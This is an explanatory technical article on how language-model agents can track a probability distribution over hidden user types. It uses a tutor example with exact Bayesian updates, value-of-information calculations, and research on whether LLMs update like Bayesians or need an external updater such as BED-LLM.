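# Bayesian Belief Tracking over Hidden User Types in Language-Model Agents

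## Hidden user types and the exact Bayesian update

Bayesian belief tracking estimates something hidden from evidence that arrives a piece at a time. It assigns a probability to each possibility and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. Engineers have long used it to locate robots in buildings and to run spoken dialogue systems. Here, a language-model agent uses it to estimate a hidden user type, the kind of person it is talking to. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, chooses what to say or do next.

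A language-model agent often starts with no record of its user, and what helps one person can be useless to another. Each reply from the user gives the agent some evidence about what type of user it is talking to. Bayes' rule determines how much the agent's belief should change in response, given a starting belief and a model of how each type of user talks. In practice, nobody has a full model of how people talk, so a language model estimates the belief instead and may not change it by the right amount. Researchers disagree about how much these errors matter and how to address them.

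A tutor agent has to teach a child how the heart works, but it cannot observe whether the child learns best from stories or from hands-on work. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents in a similar simulated classroom, and the formal set-up below comes from that paper.

A user type is a hidden property of the user, such as a learning style or a set of preferences, that affects how the user replies and what helps them. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over user types at a given point in the conversation, for example "story 0.5, hands-on 0.5". The prior is the belief before a given piece of evidence, and the posterior is the belief after it. The likelihood is the probability that a user of a given type would give the observed reply to what the agent said. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose what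 to say, given the conversation and its belief.

### A conversation with one hidden part

The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is the standard model for acting without seeing the whole situation. The tutor's situation consists of the conversation so far, sₜ, which the tutor can see, and the child's type, u, which is hidden and stays the same throughout. At each turn the tutor sends a message aₜ, the child answers, and the conversation becomes sₜ₊₁. The child's answer depends on the type, and so does the reward, since the same lesson is worth more to one child than to another. The tutor aims to maximize its total reward over the conversation, usually with later rewards counting for a little less.

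Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, split an agent of this kind into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which chooses actions based on it. They also explained why the estimator should keep a whole distribution rather than only its best guess. An agent that is lost may do well to ask for directions, but a best guess does not record how uncertain the agent is. A correctly computed belief contains all the information in the history about the hidden part of the state, so the agent gains nothing more about it by rereading the history.

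Treating the user's type as fixed is a convenient assumption. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (Lison, 2013) uses a more general rule, in which the agent first adjusts its old belief for the chance that the user's intention has changed since the last turn, then updates on the new utterance. This adjustment is unnecessary if the type is fixed, but it matters when users change their goals. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) models users who add to their request, revise it or switch to another task. An agent that treated their early messages as evidence about one permanent goal would misjudge what they currently want. A student's learning style probably stays the same throughout a lesson on the heart, but what someone wants for dinner may change while they are discussing it.

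### The update rule

With a fixed type, Bayes' rule takes this form:

bₜ₊₁(u) ∝ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, u) · bₜ(u)

Here bₜ(u) is the prior, the probability the tutor assigns to type u before the reply. T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, u) is the likelihood, the probability that a child of type u responds to the tutor's message aₜ with the reply that turns conversation sₜ into sₜ₊₁. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each type's product of prior and likelihood by the total over all types makes the results sum to one. The result for type u, bₜ₊₁(u), is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next reply. "Exact update" means this change of belief, for a stated prior and likelihood.

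For two types the rule is easier to handle as odds. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one type divided by the likelihood under the other, and

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

Suppose the tutor starts at even odds between "story" and "hands-on" and asks how the child likes to learn new things. The child gives an answer that has probability 0.6 from a story learner and 0.2 from a hands-on learner. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the belief in "story" rises to 0.75. A second reply has likelihoods 0.5 and 0.1, a ratio of 5, which raises the odds to 15:1 and the belief to 0.94. If the tutor had started with a prior of 0.2 for "story", perhaps because most of its earlier pupils preferred to build things, the same two replies would have raised the belief to 0.79.

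| | Likelihood if "story" | Likelihood if "hands-on" | Likelihood ratio | Belief in "story" from a prior of 0.5 | Belief in "story" from a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reply | | | | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After the first reply | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| After the second reply | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

A reply changes the belief only through its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that reply from one user type divided by its probability from the other. A reply that both types would give equally often has a ratio of 1 and leaves the belief unchanged, however long or friendly it is.

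The likelihood of each of the child's replies depends on the tutor's message before it, since "yes" means one thing after "shall I tell you a story?" and another after "shall we build a pump?". But the tutor's choice of message is not itself evidence about the child's type. For a given type, the probability of the whole conversation is the product of the likelihoods of the child's replies and the probabilities that the tutor would send each of its messages at that point. The tutor cannot see the type, so the probabilities of its messages are the same for every type and cancel when we compare types. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, make the same argument for a platform that shows a user pairs of chatbot answers and learns the user's tastes from the choices. The platform picks each pair from the earlier choices and a random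 draw, so its picks add no terms to the likelihood.

They caution that multiplying the probabilities of their simulated users' choices is valid only once the tastes are given, because the choices are not independent otherwise. The tutor's case is similar. Before the child has said anything, the tutor should expect the second reply in the table with probability 0.3, the average of 0.5 and 0.1. After the first reply, that probability rises to 0.4, because the child is now more likely to be a story learner. The replies are correlated because they both depend on the child's type, which is also why the tutor can learn about the type from them.

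### From a belief to a choice of lesson

A belief earns its keep by changing what the agent does. For each possible message, the agent averages the reward over the types, weighting each type by its probability:

expected reward of a = Σ bₜ(u) · R(sₜ, a | u), summed over all types u,

where R(sₜ, a | u) is the reward for saying a at this point to a user of type u. Let a lesson that suits the child be worth 10 points and one that does not be worth 0. At even odds either lesson has an expected reward of 5. At 0.75 the story lesson is worth 7.5 and the hands-on lesson 2.5.

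Now suppose the tutor can ask its first question before choosing a lesson, but asking loses 1 point because it tries the child's patience. With probability 0.4, the child gives the story-like answer, the tutor's belief in "story" rises to 0.75, and the best lesson is worth 7.5. With probability 0.6, the child gives some other answer, the belief in "story" falls to one third, and the best lesson is the hands-on one, worth about 6.7. The average is 7, compared with 5 for choosing a lesson immediately. This gain of 2 points exceeds the 1-point loss, so the tutor should ask. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent around this comparison. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, meaning its expected gain minus the loss from asking, and commits as soon as no question has a positive net value.

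At a belief of 0.75, the second question is worth nothing, because the tutor would choose the story lesson whatever the child answered. The answer in the table would raise the belief to 0.94, and any other answer would lower it to 0.63, which still favors the story. The tutor would learn something about the child from the question, but the child's reaction to the story would provide evidence anyway. A tutor that looks only one question ahead can, however, miss the value of asking two. From a prior of 0.2, the first question alone is also worth nothing, since even a story-like answer raises the belief only to 0.43. Both questions together can raise it to 0.79 and change the choice, so the pair is worth 0.44 points before subtracting the penalty for asking. That is too little to justify asking them here, but with a smaller penalty it could be enough.

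High stakes favour asking. In a well-known puzzle from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. At even odds, opening a door has an expected value of −45. An agent with one move left should listen unless it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. With many moves left, the best policy from even odds is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which gives a belief of about 0.97 by the odds rule. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five.

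Kaelbling and colleagues note that averaging rewards over a belief can seem to reward an agent for merely believing that it is in a good position. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so a belief of 0.75 is right three times in four and the average is the true expected reward. If the belief doesn't come from a correct model, the average may differ from what the agent will actually get.

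### Free text and the belief function

The exact update is practical when replies come from a short list. Lison's system was a small robot that took spoken orders. It sorted everything the user said into 16 kinds of dialogue act, and the user could have 11 intentions, so the table of probabilities linking intentions to acts could be estimated from data. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, limit the possible replies by using multiple-choice questions. They define a finite list of personas and have a language model estimate in advance how each persona would answer each question. When a real user answers, the program looks up the probability of that answer for each persona, multiplies it by the persona's current probability, and normalises the results.

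Nobody can write out such a table for free text. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10⁸⁰ different twenty-word strings, and the tutor would need the probability of the child's exact reply under each user type, given the conversation so far. The figures of 0.6 and 0.2 were probabilities for a kind of reply. Any particular sentence has a tiny probability under both types, and the update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities.

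One can get such numbers from a language model by instructing it to play a story learner, reading off the probability it gives to the child's exact words, doing the same for a hands-on learner, and dividing. With two types, this requires only two extra evaluations per reply. But the ratio also depends on things other than learning style, such as spelling, mood and how talkative the child is. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), which uses the same split between a visible conversation and a hidden user goal, points out that users with identical goals can phrase their requests in very different ways. Small errors also compound. If the ratio is off by 5% per word, always in the same direction, it is off by a factor of about 2.7 after twenty words, which is nearly as large as the effect of the first reply in the example.

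Computation becomes the obstacle once the types are richer than two labels. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) let the hidden quantity be anything from an animal to a paragraph about somebody's taste in films, and they judge full Bayesian updating impractical there because approximating the posterior takes too many calls to the model. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) uses an approximate belief, which the system adjusts each turn to fit both the user's latest words and its forecast of how the user's state would develop.

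Wan and colleagues compute the belief directly from the conversation instead of updating it after each message. The conversation sₜ₊₁ contains every earlier message, so applying the update repeatedly from a starting belief b₀ is equivalent to computing bₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ₊₁), where f maps the full conversation to a distribution over types and has b₀ built in. This form lets them replace the Bayesian f with another belief function, meaning any procedure that takes the conversation so far and returns a distribution over user types, whether or not it follows Bayes' rule. They use a prompted or trained language model and assume that it makes the best possible use of the conversation. *PABU* (2026) justifies learning a substitute for agents in general on the grounds that an ideal mapping from history to belief exists in principle but is unknown.

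The user model is the model that either serves as the belief function or supplies its likelihoods. In the simplest case, it uses in-context learning, which is a model's adaptation to the text in front of it without any change to its weights. One pastes in the conversation and asks what sort of learner the child is. Choudhury and colleagues distinguish this from Bayes' rule by writing p(a | b) for a belief that comes from conditioning a joint distribution on the evidence, and p(a; b) for one that depends on the evidence only because the evidence was in the prompt. Every output of a prompted model has the form p(a; b), and one has to check whether it also agrees with some p(a | b).

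### Where a belief function can depart from the rule

A belief function can go wrong before the child types anything if its set of types is incomplete. A child who learns best by arguing is neither a story learner nor a hands-on learner, but the two probabilities must still sum to one. If this child's reply has a probability of 0.003 under "story" and 0.001 under "hands-on", the belief in "story" moves from 0.5 to 0.75, as it did before, even though neither type explains the reply well. The prior can also be wrong. Choudhury and colleagues found that priors elicited from a language model typically put far too much confidence in a few possibilities, and under Bayes' rule a type that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the user says.

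The likelihoods can also be wrong. If the user model overestimates how often hands-on learners give the first reply, at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ratio shrinks from 3 to 1.5 and the belief rises only to 0.60. A function with correct likelihoods can still fail at accumulation, which means combining them. It might omit an early reply or give extra weight to the latest one. Counting the first reply twice would turn odds of 15:1 into 45:1 and raise the belief from 0.94 to 0.98. A subtler error can occur when users repeat themselves. When a child says "stories, like I told you", the words add almost no new evidence, because a child of either type who had already said so would probably say so again. The exact rule accounts for this because its likelihood depends on the earlier conversation, but a function that scores each message by itself would treat the repeated answer as new evidence.

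The agent can also mistake its own words for evidence about the user. If the tutor opens with a story about a superhero who travels through the bloodstream, much of the transcript is storytelling that didn't come from the child. By the cancellation argument, the story should count only as context for the child's answer, but a model that reads the whole transcript at once has no built-in way to keep the two speakers' words separate.

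The measured belief also depends on elicitation, the method used to get a belief out of a model. Researchers can ask the model for a number, read the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, examine its internal activations, or infer the belief from its choices. These methods can disagree, and each has quirks. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presents the types as lettered options and reads the probability of each letter. Because models can favour an option for its place in the list, it repeats the question with the options rotated through every position and combines the answers. An apparent failure to update may therefore come from how the question was asked rather than from what the model has inferred about the user.

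### Exact relative to what

Measuring any of these departures requires a Bayesian reference, which is the exact posterior in a test where the prior and likelihood are known. Researchers usually measure the gap with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions agree and 1 when they do not overlap. If the reference for the tutor is 0.94 and the model's reported probability is 0.75, the distance is 0.19.

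An exact posterior depends on the chosen prior and likelihood. The tutors that ended at 0.94 and 0.79 both updated exactly on the same replies, but they started from different priors. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) observe in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that a rational posterior is well defined only relative to a prior, so they impose one prior on every agent they compare when scoring a model's updates. The likelihood needs the same care. Samanta and colleagues fitted four user types to a public collection of film ratings and computed the exact posterior under that fitted model. The language models in the test were given only each type's average rating for each film, while the reference used the full spread of ratings, so Samanta and colleagues treat the reference as an upper bound and expect the language models to fall somewhat short of it.

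A distance of zero shows that a belief function agrees with a stated user model, but not that the user model fits any actual child. Wang and colleagues note that the assumed prior is rarely exact in practice, and they judge beliefs by how well those beliefs predict people's later answers. A function could pass this test and fail the distance test, or the reverse.

There are three main views on how an agent should form its belief. The first is that language models already perform something close to the Bayesian update when they read a conversation. Filbry and colleagues trace this idea to work describing in-context learning as implicit inference about a hidden concept. The second is that the update should happen outside the language model, which supplies inputs such as candidate types and likelihoods for ordinary code to combine. The third, proposed in Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason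 like Bayesians*, is that the model should be trained to imitate an exact updater, because without such training it tends to fall back on crude rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

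## The case that language models already update like Bayesians

If a language model already performs the Bayesian update when it reads a conversation, an agent needs no separate component to track its user. The tutor's designers could put the transcript in the prompt and rely on the model to weigh the child's replies correctly. Pretraining gives a reason to expect this ability. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text written by many kinds of people. The kind of person writing affects which words come next, so a model cannot predict perfectly without taking that into account.

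### Why perfect prediction implies a belief about the author

A large collection of lesson transcripts could come half from story learners and half from hands-on learners, with no labels to tell them apart. If the children give the two replies at the same rates as in the earlier example, the second reply follows the first in 40% of cases. A model that predicts these transcripts perfectly must therefore assign the second reply a probability of 0.4 after the first. The tutor should assign the same probability once its belief in "story" has risen to 0.75, because 0.4 is the average of the two types' predictions (0.5 and 0.1), weighted by the exact posterior.

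The general form is

p(next words | text) = Σ p(next words | text, u) · p(u | text), summed over all types u.

This is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any body of text and any way of sorting its authors into types. The last factor is the posterior, and its prior is each type's share of the text.

Pretraining pushes a model towards this average. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Over many occurrences of the same context, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. A model that ignored the first reply would give the second a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.4, and its average loss at that point would be about 0.03 bits higher. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove in general that the predictor with the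 lowest possible loss is exactly this posterior-weighted average. They add that the theorem does not establish whether any particular network can represent or learn that predictor.

The model's predictions imply the number 0.75, since 0.4 lies three quarters of the way from 0.1 to 0.5, even if the model doesn't store that number anywhere. The claim is that a perfect predictor responds to text as if it held the exact posterior over authors, whatever happens inside it.

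### From authors to prompts

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this reasoning to explain in-context learning, and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to do so. They asked why a model given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" continues with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples. In their account, each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which governs how its words follow one another, and the model has to infer that concept to predict the document well. When given a prompt, the model uses the same kind of inference to find the concept that the examples share.

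The difficulty is that such a prompt looks unlike any real document. Biographies go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and hardly ever from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can succeed anyway, under these assumptions:

- The model matches its training distribution exactly, and each concept in that distribution is a hidden Markov model, which generates text from a hidden state that changes at random from step to step.
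- The concept behind the prompt is one of the training concepts, and its prior is above zero.
- No transition between hidden states is impossible under the right concept, so an odd prompt never rules it out.
- The separator between examples does not strongly favour one concept over another.

They also require each example to carry more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples can cancel. The odds of every wrong concept then shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, just as the odds against "story" shrink when the child keeps giving story-like replies. Longer examples help because they provide more evidence per join.

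The theorem guarantees that the model's most likely answer becomes the best one in the limit of infinitely many examples. A tutor with only two replies as evidence also needs an accurate probability, because its decision to ask another question depends on whether its belief is 0.75 or 0.94.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. The networks learned from prompts and did better with more and longer examples. They failed to learn from prompts when the training text had only one concept or when the prompts were built from concepts absent from training. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%, whereas an updater that treated the examples as independent would give the same answer in any order.

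The argument settles little about an imperfect predictor, because two networks can predict text almost equally well and still differ a good deal in how well they use the evidence in a prompt. In one comparison, their best transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, answered 84.7% of prompts correctly on one version of the data. An LSTM, an older design that reads text through a running memory, answered 95.8% correctly despite a slightly worse prediction loss (1.35 against 1.33).

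### Tests with a known posterior

Ordinary text has no exact posterior to compare a model with, so Agarwal and colleagues built artificial tasks that have one and called them Bayesian wind tunnels. In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner. The network sees some of the pairs and has to predict the partner of a new symbol. The correct prediction gives equal probability to every unused partner, so after 12 pairs, each of the 8 remaining partners should get a probability of one eighth.

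Recalling codes from training would not help a network pass the first task, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes and every training batch used new ones. The second task has a hidden state that changes at random among five values, rather like a user whose intention shifts during a conversation. Each sequence has its own newly drawn probabilities, which the network receives at the start and must combine with the symbols that follow. Recall would not help here either, because even a rough count gives more than 10⁴⁰ versions of the task.

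Agarwal and colleagues scored the networks by entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the tutor's belief has 0.81 bits at 0.75 and 0.34 bits at 0.94. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters, which is small by current standards, differed from the exact entropy by an average of 0.003 bits on the codes and 0.000075 bits on the changing state. Plain feedforward networks of the same size received the same context but had no mechanism for relating one position to another, and they were off by about 1.85 and 0.4 bits. On sequences two and a half times as long as those in training, the transformer's error was still only 0.029 bits, which suggests it had learned a procedure it could keep applying.

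Two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured total variation distance. The distance was 0.027 for new symbols in the code task and 0.018 in the other task, roughly the gap between a belief of 0.94 and one of 0.92. These results are still very good, though less striking than the entropy figures. A second transformer of similar size, trained to compare architectures, was off by 0.049 bits on the changing state, so the smallest error is also partly due to a well-chosen configuration.

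Inferring what kind of child a tutor is teaching is more like inferring a family of codes than a single code. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested whether a small transformer could infer the family, using codes over 16 symbols. Half the sequences used an arbitrary code, and half used a code that only swaps symbols in pairs, so that if it sends 3 to 9, it must send 9 to 3. In their worked example, the belief in a swapping code is 0.55 after two unrevealing input-output pairs. An arbitrary code would complete a swap at that point only about once in 14 times, so seeing one raises the belief to 0.95. The transformer's predictions implied a belief within 0.004 of the exact one on average.

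The same kind of network failed completely when the family consisted of rules of the form ax + b in modular arithmetic. Its implied belief was off by 0.87 on average, and a network nine times larger did no better. The theorem about the lowest possible loss also applies to this task, but training never found the solution. Dalal and colleagues leave open whether another training method would find it.

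### Coin flips and the prior

The wind-tunnel networks were trained on the same task used to test them. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested ready-made language models on a biased coin, a problem with an equally clear answer, and read the probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails". (Samanta and colleagues have since delivered coin flips one message at a time.) Before any flips, every model gave heads the higher probability. Telling the models how often the coin landed on heads helped little. Models without instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat model, still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated figure.

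Showing the models actual flips worked much better. As few as three flips improved the predictions markedly, although even a hundred did not close the gap entirely. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error comes from bad priors rather than bad updates. This would be good news for an agent, because enough evidence outweighs a bad prior.

Their own data complicate that conclusion. They fitted an updater that keeps a running count of heads and tails and multiplies the old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip. Setting γ = 1 gives the exact updater for a coin with a fixed bias, but that version did not fit the models' predictions. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, a memory of about eight flips, and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, a memory of about two. Instruction tuning also lowered γ for Gemma 2 but raised it for Mistral 7B, from 0.69 to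 0.91.

Some forgetting was appropriate in this test because the coin switched from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through. But a memory of two flips is far too short for a coin that switches only once in a hundred flips. If a user's type is fixed, forgetting earlier replies is an error in the update, and changing the prior won't correct it.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took the prior out of the comparison by looking only at changes in belief. For two possibilities c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they compute two quantities from a model's own word probabilities:

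expected update = log [p(x | c₁) / p(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [p(c₁ | x) / p(c₂ | x)] − log [p(c₁) / p(c₂)]

Under Bayes' rule the two are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them over many pairs and pieces of evidence.

One of their examples uses the statement "I prefer reading social observers" as evidence of a speaker's favourite author. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns those words four times as much probability when the speaker is a fan of Jane Austen as when the speaker is a fan of Shakespeare. The expected update is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, which is 2. If the model's odds on Austen were 1:2 beforehand, they should become 2:1. Suppose they only reach 1:1, an observed update of 1, and that two more pieces of evidence have expected updates of −2 and 4 but observed updates of −1 and 2. The correlation between expected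 and observed updates is then 1, even though every observed update is half the size it should be.

The shortfall shows up in the gradient, which is the slope of the line that best predicts observed updates from expected ones. It should be 1, and in this example it is 0.5. Imran and colleagues report both measures for five model families without instruction tuning, along with how often the observed and expected updates were in the same direction. Each cell below goes from a smaller model to a larger one.

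| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Gradient | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.61 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12.00 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 → 10.31 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 → 8.03 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 → 14.77 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |

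Larger models are more coherent. Across all the models tested, the coefficient has a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. But no model's gradient reached one half, and even the best model updated in the wrong direction, judged by its own likelihoods, about a quarter of the time. Imran and colleagues could not explain why the updates were too small, but they found that the gradient fell as the evidence text became less probable. This is a concern for conversation, where any particular reply is very improbable.

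With a gradient of 0.5, the tutor's two replies would multiply the odds by about 3.9 instead of 15, and its belief would end at 0.79 instead of 0.94. An exact updater that started from a prior of 0.2 also ended at 0.79. The final belief alone cannot show whether the prior or the update was wrong, so attributing the error to the prior requires measuring the intermediate updates.

Imran and colleagues chose a correlation between the expected and observed updates over the average squared gap between them. A model that gave every word the same probability would have expected and observed updates of zero, and so would get a perfect score on the squared gap. Their coefficient takes the likelihoods from the model under test, so a model with a mistaken idea of what Austen's readers like could still score 1. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which applies the coefficient to an agent's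 beliefs about other players' hidden identities, describes it as a measure of self-consistency.

This may be why size mattered much more here than with coins. Gupta and colleagues compared the predictions of Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters with the true bias of a coin and found no clear benefit from size. A larger model can follow its own likelihoods more closely without getting closer to the right answer. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments in which modern models failed a test of coherence by violating the martingale property, a condition that Bayesian learners must meet when the order of the data carries no information.

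### What the argument needs to cover users

The argument applies to the tutor's pupil only if the training text contains people like that pupil, in enough variety for the model to learn how each type talks. Xie and colleagues' networks failed on concepts absent from their training data. Even when the type is present, its prior is its share of the training text, and people who write a lot online may not be representative of those who sign up for lessons.

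The conversation must also resemble the text the model learned from. Human teachers often know their pupils, so in a transcript of a real lesson, a teacher's decision to tell a story is some evidence that the child likes stories. A perfect predictor of such transcripts would correctly use that evidence. But the tutor agent chooses its messages without knowing the child's type, so the same inference would be a mistake.

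Finally, the network has to be able to compute the posterior, and training has to find a way to do it. The theorem guarantees neither, as the failure on ax + b rules shows. The incentive to learn the computation can also be weak, as with the 0.03 bits at stake in the child's second reply. If two types of user need different lessons but write the same way, telling them apart would not improve the model's predictions, though an exact updater could not distinguish them from their replies either.

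### From small networks to chat models

One objection is that a small network trained on one puzzle is weak evidence about a chat model, which has billions of parameters and learned from text of every sort. Instruction tuning makes the two even less alike. It trains the chat model to give good answers instead of predicting what people write, so the theorem about perfect prediction no longer describes what the model is trained to do.

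Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) offer a partial reply in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*. In their small networks, internal activations had lined up along a direction that tracked how uncertain the exact posterior was. They found the same pattern in several families of full-scale language models. They then gave the models lists of labelled words, such as "happy is positive", and compared each model's uncertainty with that of an exact updater as the list grew. Qwen2.5-7B was off by 0.23 bits on average, Phi-2 by 0.31, Llama-3.2-1B by 0.36 and Pythia-410M by 0.44. For comparison, the tutor's entropy falls by 0.47 bits when its belief goes from 0.75 to 0.94. When the labels were shuffled, which destroyed the evidence, the activations moved little or not at all along the internal direction.

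DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which uses a compressed form of attention, was off by 0.59 bits, and its main internal direction was unrelated to the exact uncertainty. In Pythia-410M, removing the direction did not damage the updating in proportion, so the direction seems to reflect the model's uncertainty without being its main source. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that language models compute true posteriors for natural language. Their result makes it more plausible that large models update roughly as the small ones do, but it does not show that the large models update accurately.

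Evidence from chat models points the same way. Dalal and colleagues gave their swapping puzzle to five commercial models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded. The models' beliefs generally moved in the right direction as evidence arrived, but even the best, GPT-4o, had an entropy error about 55 times that of the small purpose-trained network. The comparison favors the small network, which had trained on the puzzle and whose full output distribution was available, while the commercial models gave only a few top probabilities or samples. GPT-4o's word probabilities gave the right answer 21.4% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing, but its written answers after step-by-step reasoning were right only 9% of the time. That result rests on one prompt wording and a small sample, but it matters for an agent that asks the model what type of user it has, because the model's word probabilities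 may reflect evidence that its written answer does not use.

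## The case for doing the update outside the language model

A chat model's written answer can leave out evidence that its word probabilities reflect, as GPT-4o's did in the swapping puzzle. One remedy is to compute the belief in ordinary code. The language model proposes possible user types and estimates how likely each type would be to give the observed reply, and the code stores the distribution over types and applies Bayes' rule. For the tutor's first reply, the model would supply 0.6 and 0.2, and the code would return 0.75 every time.

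### Hand-built user models

Programmers used Bayesian models to infer what software users needed long before language models existed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Microsoft group did this in the 1990s, using people's background, actions and queries. The group's prototypes became the basis of the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97.

A later Microsoft prototype, the Bayesian Receptionist, kept explicit probabilities for whether a visitor was speaking to it, whether it had recognised the words correctly and what the visitor wanted. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2013) describes a visitor who says "I'm here to visit Fred Smith. Can you contact him?" The speech recogniser transcribed the second sentence as "way you contact in", but the system still gave a high probability that the person's goal was a visit and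 offered to call Fred Smith. It chose questions by comparing their expected benefits, looking one step ahead.

These systems took a lot of manual work. Paek and Horvitz first designed their networks by hand, using variables from psychological research on conversation. Lison's robot learned its probabilities from simulated conversations based on eight recordings of real users. A plain table of probabilities had 228 parameters to learn. Six hand-written if-then rules reduced that to 14, and the robot learned faster with them. A language model could spare designers much of this work, because it can estimate how a story learner would answer a question that nobody planned for.

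*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) applies the same division of labour to Avalon, a game in which players have secret roles. A language model interprets the players' talk, while a factor graph, a network of variables linked by constraints, tracks the probabilities of the roles. The combination competes with much larger language models. Avalon's rules help a good deal, though, because they give some events a more definite meaning than anything a pupil says to a tutor. A failed quest, for example, means that at least one member of the party was Evil.

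### How BED-LLM builds a belief

BED-LLM, the system from Choudhury and colleagues, doesn't need a fixed list of possibilities. Their main test is the game 20 Questions, in which BED-LLM has to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing by asking a second language model yes-or-no questions.

Choudhury and colleagues distinguish p(a | b), true conditioning, from p(a; b), mere dependence on a prompt. In probability theory, choosing a celebrity and then an answer gives the same joint distribution as choosing an answer and then a celebrity who fits it. With a language model, the two orders generally give different joint distributions, so the designer has to pick one. BED-LLM starts with the celebrity and has the model predict the answer for that person. Choudhury and colleagues prefer this order because a model's uncertainty between "yes" and "no" is easier to measure, and more meaningful, than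 its uncertainty over all famous people.

At each turn, BED-LLM builds its belief in three steps:

1. It shows the model the questions and answers so far and asks for a varied list of candidates, aiming for at least 15. It asks for one list because separate requests keep returning the same few names. In one test, 200 separate samples clustered on a handful of people, such as Vincent van Gogh.
2. For each candidate, it goes back through the earlier questions and reads the probability that the model gives to each answer received. It discards the candidate if any of these probabilities is below 0.2.
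3. It adds the previous turn's candidates if they also fit the latest answer, removes duplicates and gives every remaining candidate the same probability.

In one game, GPT-4o-mini had already learned that the target was a man associated with civil rights or social justice, but its list still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. The second step removed both.

Choudhury and colleagues place this procedure somewhere between in-context and Bayesian updating. Applied to the tutor's two types, the filter would keep "hands-on" after the first reply, because a hands-on learner would give that reply with probability 0.2, which is not below the threshold. Both types would stay at 0.5, although the exact posterior for "story" is 0.75. A hands-on learner would give the second reply with probability only 0.1, so the filter would discard that type and raise the belief in "story" to 1 instead of 0.94.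 Elimination suits 20 Questions, where most answers clearly fit a candidate or don't, better than it suits users, whose replies usually favour one type without ruling out the others.

### Scoring the next question

BED-LLM then generates candidate questions, 15 in the guessing game, and asks the one with the highest expected information gain. For a question x with possible answers y, this is

EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − Σ b(u) · H[p(y | x, u)], summed over all candidates u.

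H is entropy in bits, and b(u) is the current belief in candidate u. The first term measures uncertainty about the answer. The second measures the average uncertainty that would remain if the target were known. The difference equals the expected fall in the entropy of the belief.

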